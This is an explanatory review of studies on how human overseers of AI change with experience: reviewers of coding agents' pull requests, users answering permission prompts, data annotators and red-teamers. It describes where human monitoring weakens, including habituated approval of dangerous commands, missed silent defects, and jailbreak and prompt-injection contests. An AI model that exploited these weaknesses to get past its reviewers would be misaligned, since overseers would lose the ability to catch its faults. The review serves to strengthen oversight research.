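| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Commented without a verdict | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
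| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The rise was fairly gradual. Restaurant inspectors, by contrast, changed mainly between their first and second visits.

"Experience" here means much less than it did for the inspectors. Half of the reviewers wrote 17 reviews or fewer, so a typical person's "late" reviews began after only eight or nine. With so few, an individual's results are mostly noise. If someone's true approval rate stayed at 33%, chance alone would give the difference between two halves of 8.5 reviews a standard deviation of

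√(2 × 0.33 × 0.67 / 8.5) ≈ 0.23

or 23 percentage points. The actual standard deviation among the 400 reviewers was 25 points. Yu and colleagues report that 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change, but these figures can't identify which individuals had really become more lenient. The average rise is much more secure.

Most of the rise in the approval rate came from a drop of 8.9 percentage points in reviews without a verdict, while requests for changes fell by 5.6 points. Fewer reviews without a verdict can raise the rate because Yu and colleagues calculated the share of reviews, not of pull requests, that ended in approval, and a person can review the same pull request several times. A reviewer who comments in two separate reviews and then approves has an approval rate of 33%. If the same reviewer later puts all the comments into one review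 and then approves, the rate is 50%, though the reviewer has still approved one pull request and may have read it just as carefully.

### Whether the reviewers changed or the code did

Approvals could have risen for everyone as agents and projects changed. To check, Yu and colleagues fitted a separate model for each of 343 reviewers, predicting approval from the number of reviews so far and the date. The average coefficient was +0.11 for experience and −0.007 for the date, so they attribute the trend to experience. But a reviewer's count rises over time, and 17 reviews are too few to separate the effects of experience and date. If the coefficients are per review and per day, comparing their sizes is also misleading because the units differ. A better test would compare people reviewing the same agent's work in the same week, one on a fifth review and another on a fiftieth.

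The median size of a pull request barely moved, which rules out the simple explanation that changes became easier to approve because they got smaller. Their quality may still have improved, since an agent can get better at writing changes of the same length.

The results vary by agent. Reviewers' approval rate for GitHub Copilot's work was 9.1 percentage points higher in their later reviews (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 12.3). The estimates for Devin, Codex and Cursor were +3.8, +1.8 and −1.4 points, and the true change could be zero for all three. However, among people who reviewed more than one agent, approval rose by 8.7 to 9.8 points for Copilot, Devin and Codex. Yu and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that the reviewers had changed, since an improvement in one agent would not make people approve another's work. But the agents all received updates during 2025 and may have improved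 together.

Between January and June 2025, the share of reviews that approved human-written code fell from 37.8% to 29.1%, while the share for agents' code rose from 30.7% to about 39%. Reviewers were therefore not becoming more lenient about all code. However, this comparison covers overlapping groups of reviewers in the same projects, and too few people had enough data for the researchers to follow them individually.

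The same pattern could appear if developers handed more of the routine changes to agents and kept the difficult ones for themselves. Approvals would then rise for agents' changes and fall for humans' changes, even if every reviewer stayed equally strict.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, so they can't tell how many of the extra approvals, if any, were of faulty code.

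### Habituation, justified trust and workload

A reviewer who has checked thirty of an agent's changes and found little wrong has good reason to spend less time on the thirty-first. This justified trust differs from habituation, in which repetition itself weakens the response, and from workload, in which the reviewer wants to look closely but has forty more changes waiting. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) makes a similar point about permission prompts, where repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work rather than growing trust.

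| Explanation | What changes in the reviewer | Approval of faults that researchers plant | What would restore scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better code | Nothing | Stays the same | Nothing to restore |
| Justified trust | Wants more evidence before objecting, because faults have become rarer | Rises, but least where a mistake would be costly | Signs that the agent's work has got worse |
| Workload | Has less time for each change | Rises when the queue is long | A shorter queue |
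| Habituation | Responds less after many similar changes | Rises with the number already seen, even if quality and workload stay the same | A break or a different task |

Planting faults can show whether reviewers have changed, but not why, because a reviewer who relaxes for good reasons will also miss more of them. To isolate habituation, researchers would have to hold quality and workload constant and vary only how many similar changes each person had already reviewed. A reviewer may also be right to trust an agent not to repeat its old faults but wrong to trust it not to make a new kind, since the thirty good changes reveal little about a failure none of them could have shown.

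Yu and colleagues favour habituation combined with growing workload as the explanation. The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a backlog. But this measure includes nights, meetings and time in the queue, and nobody recorded how long reviewers spent reading. Longer waits also had little relation to approval. Overload alone should have led reviewers to approve more human-written code too, unless they saved their effort for reviewing colleagues' work.

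The paper's main evidence for habituation is the 22% fall in inline comments. It argues that reviewers whose trust was justified would approve more often but inspect just as closely. Comments also tended to fall most among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most (a correlation of −0.56).

This argument relies on comments as a measure of effort, but people usually comment because they have found something to criticise. If the code improves, a reviewer who reads every line will approve more and comment less. Approvals and comments also come from the same reviews, so a change in one can produce a change in the other. Suppose that approving reviews contain no inline comments. In the first tenth, the other 72.1% of reviews would then have averaged 1.01 / 0.721 = 1.40 comments each. If that average stayed the same while the share of non-approving reviews fell to 57.6%, the overall figure would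 fall to 1.40 × 0.576 = 0.81, close to the actual 0.79. Some approvals come with comments, so this calculation overstates the effect, but the fall in comments may add little evidence beyond the rise in approvals.

Some comments also have little to do with finding faults. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) analysed the same collection of pull requests and found that 28% of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human-written code. A reviewer who learns to give an agent better instructions at the start might write fewer of these comments while checking just as much.

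Duma and colleagues also found that 61% of agents' pull requests received no review, so reviewers' experience can't affect whether they catch faults in those changes.

### What the comments contained

If reviewers were only skimming, their comments might become vaguer as well as rarer. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, tested this with 10,104 inline comments from the same 400 reviewers. They measured how varied and unpredictable each comment's wording was, how often it referred to specific code, and whether it asked a question or suggested an action.

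None of the four measures declined reliably with experience. For example, 73% of comments in the first tenth contained a question or a suggested action, compared with 71% in the last tenth. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but their comments were about as specific as before, and the average length stayed at about 17.5 words.

This is mild evidence against a general decline in care. It doesn't rule out habituation, because a reviewer who approves a change without reading it leaves no comment to measure. The average could therefore stay steady even if reviewers commented carefully on some changes and approved the rest unread.

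Yu and colleagues did find that individual reviewers' comments changed over time. They used a language model to represent each comment as a point in space, with similar comments close together. A reviewer's earlier and later comments were further apart than two randomly chosen groups of that person's comments would be, but different reviewers' comments moved in different directions. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a drift in personal style. It could equally reflect a change of subject, since someone who moves from reviewing databases to reviewing web pages will write about different things.

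The follow-up also reports the rise in approval and describes it as replicated. But it has the same lead author and uses the same 11,429 reviews, so it was almost bound to find the same rise and is not an independent replication. It describes approval of human-written code as showing no directional change, while the first paper describes a decline. In both papers, approval of human-written code shows no rise like the one for agents.

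### How experienced users supervise an agent

People who use coding agents every day can accumulate far more experience than the reviewers in AIDev. In February 2026, Anthropic published records of how Claude Code users' behaviour changes with practice. New users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of the data, *Measuring agent autonomy*. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work the agent does in response to one message), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

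Experienced users therefore seem to stop approving each step and instead watch the work, intervening when it goes wrong. This could be an improvement if it leaves them more attention for the steps that matter.

However, the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it seems. A user who must approve each action can stop the agent by refusing an approval prompt. Once the prompts are off, interrupting is the main way to stop it, so interruptions could rise even if the user objected no more often. The figures also don't show how many harmful actions either group caught.

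Growing trust may not explain all of the rise in automatic approval. By default, users had to approve each action. Anthropic's account, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), suggests that part of the rise may come from users changing this setting to suit their preference for more independence as they learned what Claude could do. People who reach 750 sessions also found the agent useful enough to keep using it, and they may have been more trusting from the start.

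A survey suggests that people who are careful in one kind of oversight are not always careful in another. Wu and colleagues questioned 203 developers, who had used coding agents for a median of 12 months. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 65 of 97 others (67%). The difference could easily be due to chance, and the odds of quick approval could plausibly be anywhere from 59% lower to 42% higher among careful reviewers than among the others.

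The survey measured how often developers approve actions quickly, which is not always a mistake. Wu and colleagues stress that approving a familiar command quickly is often sensible, and developers were counted as quick approvers even if they did this for only one of seven types of action. Still, 21% of respondents said they often let agents read passwords or other sensitive files without close review. Developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions quickly (70%, compared with 43% of those who knew of none). This difference remained after adjusting for how long and how often they had used agents. Heavier users may hear about more problems and also face more prompts, but knowing that things go wrong evidently isn't enough to make people check.

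### Dangerous commands late in a session

Researchers can count misses directly when they plant the faults themselves. The largest test of this kind is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers to use Claude Code in a practice environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the company replaced one ordinary permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command.

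Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the closest match so far to the pattern expected from habituation, because scrutiny fell as the number of prompts rose within a single session with the same agent.

The decline has other possible explanations. Testers may have been tired or in a hurry to finish. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the people who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest all along. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk.

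The test also doesn't show whether testers stopped noticing danger or stopped objecting to it, because Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused harmless prompts at each stage. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of prompts. If the testers refused 3% of harmless prompts throughout, their sensitivity (d') fell from 0.93 to 0.24, and by the end they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If that rate instead fell from 3% to 0.5%, their sensitivity stayed the same and they only became less willing to refuse.

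Anthropic used these results to argue for its own product, an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Since August 2026, that check has replaced individual prompts as the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Many users will see far fewer prompts. This should reduce habituation, but it also gives users less practice at judging commands.

Users approve plans less readily, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code submits before starting work. They may read plans more closely because plans are less frequent and easier to understand. But they can also reject a plan because they want a different design, so the rejection rate isn't evidence that they would spot a dangerous step.

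In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action. Another first set general rules, such as always asking before spending money, and then faced about 11 prompts. The second group blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach, and a person had approved most of what got through. The groups differed in more than the number of prompts, so this doesn't refute habituation, but a designer can't assume that cutting prompts will make people more careful.

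### Hidden mistakes and programming skill

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of experience so far. Thirty-six people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a mistake that made an automatic check fail in two others. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements or failed in an unusual case. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

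Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The success rate rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable relation to success, so the study provides no evidence that practice at delegating to agents makes people better or worse at detecting defects.

These groups were small, with six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill. With 36 people, the study could also have been too small to detect a moderate benefit or harm from experience with agents. Among inspectors, familiarity with one particular system did the most consistent harm, but the experiment did not test this because the researchers built the interface for the study.

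People who missed a silent defect rarely suspected it. In 34 of 43 such cases (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The solution had passed the check, which probably reassured them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers who supervised agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Reviewers who assumed this here would miss every silent defect.

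Halfway through, participants saw the results of their first three solutions. They resolved 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards. This fits Kahneman and Klein's view that people learn from finding out what they missed. But every participant received feedback, so some of the gain may have come from practice with the tasks.

The effect of a visible failure seems to have been brief. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the check had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If this holds up, a single success may undo the caution that a failure creates, much faster than habituation over months or a sensible estimate of the agent's reliability would suggest. But the 1 of 11 figure comes from only six people, and the silent defects varied greatly in difficulty.

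*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of failure, in which an attacker manipulates an agent into misleading its own user. In the basic condition, participants noticed something odd in only 8.6% of cases, with a rate of 6.8% for people with technical expertise and 9.6% for others. The paper calls this gap an "Expert's Paradox" but reports no significance test for it, and with 69 experts and 114 others, chance could easily produce it. How often participants used AI made no significant difference.

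Participants who had previously had a bad experience with AI, or were unsure whether they had, noticed attacks more often (9.5%, compared with 5.0% for other participants). Past failures may have taught them what to look for, or they may have been readier to call things suspicious. The study can't separate these explanations because every scenario contained an attack, so there was no false-alarm rate.

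### What reviewers expect AI to get wrong

None of these experiments tested whether long experience with one agent makes reviewers more likely to miss a new kind of fault. They used kinds of fault that programmers already know, such as dangerous commands and code that fails in unusual cases. *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, an eye-tracking study by Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), gives some idea of how reviewers could come to miss new kinds. In the study, 32 software practitioners reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as written by an AI model.

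Participants looked at the labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer for one complex passage, but their eyes moved through it in steps of about the same length, so they did not seem to read it in finer detail. Of the 32 participants, 12 said they looked for different things in AI-written code. Those who trusted AI more tended to expect sound logic but untidy code, so they checked readability and style, while those who trusted it less expected and checked for mistakes in logic. Both groups based their expectations partly on earlier experience with AI tools.

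Khojah and colleagues planted faults to make the code realistic but did not score who found them, so it is unknown how much these expectations hurt fault detection. The expectations could be useful while they remain accurate. But when an agent changes, a reviewer who has learned to expect untidy code with sound logic may check the style of the new version, find it tidy, and approve a mistake in the logic.

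## Studies of data annotators as they gain experience

Reviewers of AI-written code approved more and commented less as they gained experience, but the code may have improved in the meantime. This problem is easier to avoid with annotators, because a researcher can give them the same item again weeks later and attribute any change in the label to the annotator.

### What annotators do and how researchers check it

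*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes between labelling (such as marking which messages contain threats), evaluation (such as choosing the better of two AI answers) and production (such as writing captions for a video).

Usually nobody knows the correct label in advance, since otherwise there would be no need for an annotator. Managers therefore check whether annotators agree with one another. Raw agreement can mislead: two annotators who each mark 95% of answers as fine, at random, will agree on about 90% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If Pₒ is the share of items on which two people agree and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

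κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of annotators and can give partial credit when two annotators choose overlapping sets of labels.

Agreement between annotators can rise even as they catch fewer faults, if they miss the same faults. Suppose two annotators check 100 answers, of which 10 have a familiar fault and 10 have a new kind. At first, both flag all the familiar faults. Each also flags five of the new ones, including two that both flag, so together they catch eight. They agree on 94 answers, and κ is 0.76. A year later, both still flag all the familiar faults but neither flags any of the new ones, so they agree on every answer and κ is 1.

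Researchers can also measure whether annotators agree with their own earlier labels, but they seldom do. Harvey and colleagues cite a count by Abercrombie and colleagues, who found such a measure in only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing. Self-agreement has a similar weakness, because an annotator who misses a fault both times scores higher than one who misses it at first and then learns to see it.

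Some teams compare annotators' answers with "gold labels", usually experts' answers for a sample of items. Two of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed warned that an unrepresentative sample will systematically fail to expose problems. A new kind of failure will almost certainly be missing from such a sample, because somebody had to know about it to include it.

### Annotators who saw more the second time

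In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) looked directly for changes in what annotators notice. They had 25 people label 1,021 AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the rest were teachers, parents and adolescents. For each dialogue, the annotators chose from a list of 20 techniques, such as flattery, and described in their own words the influencer's intentions, the target's reaction and the likely consequences.

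Each annotator labelled 30 dialogues, spent about two weeks on another 174 or 175, and then labelled the first 30 again from scratch. The second set of descriptions mostly covered more than the first, which is the opposite of what we would expect if practice narrowed attention.

| Part of the description | Broader the second time | Narrower the second time |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 44% | 23% |
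| Reactions | 47% | 21% |
| Intentions | 40% | 28% |

Experts improved the most, from an average of 2.28 consequences listed per dialogue at first to 3.27 at the end, while the other annotators barely changed, from 2.45 to 2.51. Everyone also got faster, with the average time per dialogue falling from 6.6 minutes to 5.9. The experts' improvement is hard to reconcile with the idea that domain expertise makes people closed-minded.

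However, the annotators were reading the same 30 dialogues for the second time. People often see more on a second reading, and the study had no comparison group that reread the dialogues without doing the work in between. The researchers also held a question-and-answer session after the first round, which may have taught annotators how much to write.

Broader descriptions are not necessarily more accurate either, and the study had no correct answers to check them against. Agreement between annotators on the techniques barely changed (alpha rose from 0.319 to 0.327, which could be chance), and their agreement with their own earlier choices was only 0.442. As an indirect test of quality, Markiewicz and colleagues gave a language model 30 labelled dialogues as examples and had it label the main set. Its labels overlapped slightly more with the annotators' when the examples came from the last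 round (0.536) than when they came from the first (0.521). But the same annotators had labelled the main set after the question-and-answer session, so the later examples may just have been a better match for their settled habits.

The list of 20 techniques stayed the same, and the annotators learned to make finer distinctions with it. In the last round they chose "liking" 25% less often and "labeling", a more specific technique, 46% more often. This is a useful skill, but a person who is entrenched in Dane's sense would also become faster and more confident at sorting things into 20 types. The study can't show how these annotators would handle a technique that wasn't on the list. One of the five people interviewed afterwards mentioned relying on recurring cues, such as repeated brand names, and that shortcut would fail on a dialogue without the cue.

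The annotators' confidence in their answers also rose by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Kahneman and Klein would not take the increase as a sign of skill, because the annotators never learned which answers were wrong.

### Three students and 3,565 tweets

A longer project, described in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), went less well. Three students labeled tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a short training phase, they worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets between mid-March and late May.

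Agreement between the students fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch of tweets to 0.60 in the last. This version of kappa assumes that random guessers would use all five labels equally often, so these values mean that two students chose the same label for about 94% of tweets at the start and 68% at the end.

The students also gave longer runs of identical labels, which the researchers interpret as labelling on autopilot. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, with a clear trend for two of the three students. But some runs occur by chance. If the tweets arrive in random order and a share pᵢ of them gets label i, the average run is

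1 / (1 − Σpᵢ²)

In the finished collection, about 15% of tweets were positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives an average run of 1.6 identical labels. A student who began to call more tweets neutral would produce longer runs even while reading each one carefully. For example, if 10% were labelled positive, 30% negative and 60% neutral, the average run would be 1.85. The longer runs could therefore reflect a change in criterion as easily as a loss of attention.

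The time between the three students' labels for the same tweet predicted disagreement better than their speed did. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Speed did not explain the disagreement, since the students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement dropped most between the fourth and fifth, after their pace had levelled off.

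Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time share a context and a level of energy. The students couldn't see one another's labels in the software, but three people who label the same tweet within a minute may well be sitting together and talking about it. The time gaps also grew as the project went on, from under a day in the first two batches to over 20 days in the last, so their effect is hard to separate from that of experience. The later batches coincided with tests and the end of term, which could also explain both the gaps and the disagreement.

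Lower agreement doesn't show who was wrong, or whether anyone was. Most disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral, which is hard to decide when political comment is indirect or ironic. With three students and no correct answers to check their labels against, the study shows that labels can drift over ten weeks, but not that the students became worse at noticing anything.

People can also change within a single session, and tired people do not always become more lenient. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants judged whether news items were real and whether a person or a model had written them. Their accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items, but after about 30 it fell and they increasingly answered "fake". *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a similar result for 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose false-alarm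 rate was 17% in the early morning and 28% in the late morning. By contrast, the testers who answered Claude Code's permission prompts became less likely to refuse. Fatigue may push people towards whichever answer is easiest or feels safest, which is approval for someone who wants an agent to finish a job.

### Months of describing pictures

The best evidence on longer periods comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (*A Glimpse Far into the Future*, 2016) analysed about nine million picture annotations collected over three to nine months. Some workers described parts of a picture, others wrote questions and answers about it, and others checked those questions and answers.

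Among workers who completed at least 100 tasks, accuracy hardly changed. It went from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions, from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and answers, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking. Checkers also became about 25% faster. Workers therefore do not always become less careful over months, even when the work is dull and repetitive.

The workers' writing became slightly more uniform. The share of distinct word pairs fell from 82% to 78% in descriptions and from 61% to 54% in questions. About 7% of those who wrote descriptions relied heavily on stock sentences that would fit almost any picture. The scoring could not detect this loss of quality because other workers voted only on whether each description was correct, and the stock sentences were true. It would also have missed any fault that all the voters overlooked.

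Hata and colleagues then tested whether workers do only the minimum required. They randomly assigned 1,134 people to a version of the checking task that required either 70% or 96% accuracy on questions with known answers. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% under both standards. The stricter standard mainly affected who stayed. Of the 267 workers who faced it and could see their own score, 200 stopped once they fell below 96%. Such dropout would make veterans look more accurate than new recruits even if nobody had improved.

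Workers also chose a method early and kept to it. Their accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of their work to within 3.4 percentage points on average. If annotators form habits that quickly, their first-day instructions may matter more than the experience they gain over the following months.

### Fixation that starts with the instructions

*Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) found that annotators copy patterns from the examples they are given. The study covered 14 collections of test questions for language models, most of them written by online workers. On average, 73% of the examples in a collection's instructions shared one pattern of wording, and about 61% of the questions that workers then wrote had the same pattern. In one collection about the duration of events, all three examples began with "how long", and so did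 88% of the questions in the test set, although workers could have asked "for how much time" or "what is the duration of".

Some of this overlap might only reflect the natural way to phrase such questions. To check, Parmar and colleagues ran a small experiment in which graduate students wrote questions from instructions with or without examples.

| Measure | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
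| Event-duration questions using "how long" | 68% | 38% |
| Questions about who or what a passage refers to, using "what is the name" | 32% | 8% |
| Different patterns in event-duration questions | 4 | 10 |
| Different patterns in the other questions | 5 | 9 |

Only ten people took part, so the percentages are rough. But the students had not done the task for long, and a few examples were still enough to narrow what they wrote. This resembles Luchins's water jug experiment, in which five practice problems created a mental set. A new overseer who has just studied a guide to known failures may therefore be as fixed on them as a veteran.

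The students were writing questions, which is closer to a red-teamer's work than to an annotator's usual job of judging outputs. Copying examples when writing doesn't prove that people would also miss faults unlike those examples when reading. It is plausible, though, given the radiologists who missed a breast mass while counting lung nodules.

Vaguer instructions can make annotators less accurate. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) randomly gave 307 annotators clear rules, incomplete rules or a general standard for labelling images. Those with clear rules were 14% more accurate than those with the standard. The distinction comes from law, where a rule might forbid driving above 55 miles per hour and a standard might forbid driving at excessive speed. Legal economists expect rules to work best for frequent, similar cases and standards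 to work best for rare, varied ones. New kinds of failure are rare and varied, but the experiment did not include any.

Laux and colleagues also suggest that experience might undo the advantage of a standard. An annotator told to mark violent images may gradually replace that instruction with a simpler private rule, such as marking only pictures of bleeding people. The annotator would then miss a picture of someone holding a gun to a hostage's head. Experience would have narrowed a task that the manager had left broad, though this suggestion is untested.

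### Readers who recognise AI-written text

Experienced people performed most impressively in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). Its paid annotators read magazine and newspaper articles and judged whether a person or a model had written each one. Four annotators who seldom used language models, or did not use them for writing, could not do this kind of task, like most participants in *Can Humans Tell?*. They labelled 57% of the AI-written articles and 52% of the human-written ones as AI-written. But the majority vote of five people who often used models for writing or editing was wrong on only 1 of 300 articles.

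Frequent use alone does not produce this skill. The researchers tested ten people who all edited AI-written text and used models often, and only four passed. The fifth participant came from a pilot group. All five were therefore chosen for being good at recognising text from GPT-4o alone. Their later results are more informative because they show whether that skill carried over to models and disguises not used in the selection.

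Each batch contained 30 AI-written and 30 human-written articles. The table gives each person's hit rate, followed by the false-alarm rate.

| Annotator | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97%, 3% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 97%, 7% | 90%, 23% |
| 2 | 97%, 0% | 80%, 30% | 87%, 10% | 90%, 10% | 87%, 10% |
| 3 | 87%, 7% | 100%, 0% | 93%, 0% | 17%, 0% | 0%, 3% |
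| 4 | 90%, 7% | 97%, 13% | 100%, 10% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| 5 | 93%, 0% | 93%, 7% | 93%, 0% | 93%, 0% | 93%, 0% |

OpenAI released o1-Pro during the study, so none of the five had seen its writing before. Four of them recognised it about as well as they had recognised the older models. For the last batch, the researchers asked the annotators which clues they used, compiled the answers into a guide, and instructed o1-Pro to write articles that avoided those clues. The same four still caught at least 87% of these articles.

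Annotator 3 did badly on the disguised articles, flagging none of the 30 written by AI and one of the 30 written by people, so this person was unable to tell them apart, not just reluctant to flag them. The annotator had come to treat contractions, slang and other informal language as signs of a human author. Unlike the earlier models, o1-Pro wrote informally, so a clue that had seemed reliable became misleading. Annotator 2, who relied heavily on a mental list of words that AI models overuse, had a milder version of the same problem with Claude, which overuses different words.

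These articles were mostly variants of a familiar case. The annotators knew that they were looking for AI authorship, and many of the old signs remained in the new models' writing. They mentioned vocabulary in 57% of their correct explanations for the ordinary o1-Pro articles and in 42% for the disguised ones. The usual checks still worked for four of the five annotators, so for them the articles did not present a new kind of failure.

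Some of the annotators' skill might also help with faults that nobody has described, because it drew on their knowledge of normal articles. When faced with o1-Pro, they wrote more about what makes text sound human, such as a journalist's habit of repeating "says" where a model writes "notes" or "explains". They also noticed that the disguised articles used titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." more often than human writers do. Klein and colleagues' naval commander used similar knowledge of what is normal to doubt a missile report, because no other ship had repeated it. But the annotators had been asked to look for machine writing. They might have been no better than anyone else at noticing, unprompted, that an article kept recommending one company's products.

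### A failure that the guidelines leave out

No study here followed annotators for months and then showed them a kind of failure their guidelines didn't cover. Hata and colleagues studied annotators over months but kept the task the same. Russell and colleagues introduced new models but told people what to look for. They also recorded how often each annotator used AI, but didn't follow anyone as that experience grew. Markiewicz and colleagues tested people before and after practice, but they reused the same dialogues and retested after only a few weeks.

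Such a study would also need to let annotators report problems that the labels don't cover. An annotator who must choose between "positive", "negative" and "neutral" can't record that a tweet looks like part of a fraud. The Setswana project's software had a comment box, but the project did not use it. If annotators notice a new fault but can't report it, their labels will look the same as those of annotators who missed it.

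For example, annotators might spend six months rating a model's answers for accuracy and politeness, then receive some answers that are accurate and polite but coax the user into revealing a password. New recruits would rate the same answers under the same guidelines, and the researchers would then ask both groups whether anything had seemed wrong. If the experienced annotators noticed the coaxing less often than the recruits, that would be evidence that experience had narrowed what they see. If they noticed it equally often but rated the answers higher, they would have learned to rate only the qualities listed on the form.

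## Red-teamers and safety testers: programmes, interviews and missed failures

No published study appears to have compared how well veteran and newly recruited red-teamers spot new kinds of failure. Several programmes have recorded their testers' experience, and a few have compared it with their success, but the organisers always chose the target in advance.

### Experience and success in programmes and contests

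*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) comes closest to such a comparison. In it, 92 people tried to write prompts that would get a language model past its safeguards. Participants rated their own knowledge of such prompts from 1 to 10, and the researchers chose the sample so that half were "novices" (1 to 5) and half were "experts" (6 to 10). People often succeeded regardless of expertise. But someone who chose a 6 may have only read about the subject, and all participants knew which failure they were trying to cause. The experiment can therefore show whether knowledge helps people produce a known failure, but not whether it helps or hinders them in recognising an unfamiliar one.

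*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme in which Anthropic gathered better data on experience. The company had built classifiers, models that screen a user's questions and the main model's answers, to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people to get past them and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that worked on ten set questions. Applicants described themselves as new to this kind of testing, as part-timers or hobbyists, or as full-time bug-bounty hunters, who are paid for finding security flaws. Most of those invited had done such testing before.

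About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Sharma and colleagues break the results down by report, participant and question, but not by experience. Anthropic could compare results by experience, since it has each person's self-description and scores. The comparison could mislead, though, because the company chose people partly for their experience and partly for their available time and ethical judgement. A newcomer who was selected probably had more time than the average veteran, and could do better for that reason alone.

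Ten set questions about weapons also measure skill at causing a known kind of harm. But the programme did reveal two problems its organisers had not planned for. One report seemed to have defeated the classifiers completely, until an investigation traced its success to a mistake in how Anthropic had deployed them. Many of the highest-scoring reports also exploited the grading scheme more than the classifiers. Both problems were faults in the programme itself, where people who concentrate on the model are least likely to look. Sharma and colleagues don't say how experienced the people behind these reports were. Even if they did, one discovery by one person out of 183 would be almost no evidence of whether more or less experienced testers are likelier to make the next.

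Public contests are larger, but their totals are no easier to interpret. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to trick 13 models working as agents. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, and the rate ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. The total includes every successful attempt, so someone who finds one weakness and exploits it five hundred times adds far more to it than someone who finds two and stops.

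One study of a capture-the-flag contest did relate players' scores to their background. In these contests, players break into practice computer systems to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that players who rated their knowledge of both AI and these contests highly got the highest scores, however much they had competed before. Among players who knew a lot about AI but little about the contests, 64% reached intermediate or high scores. Among those who knew little about either, 85% completed one challenge at most. Knowledge seems to have mattered more than experience of competing. But the organisers had hidden every flag themselves, so the contest didn't test whether players could find something that nobody knew was there.

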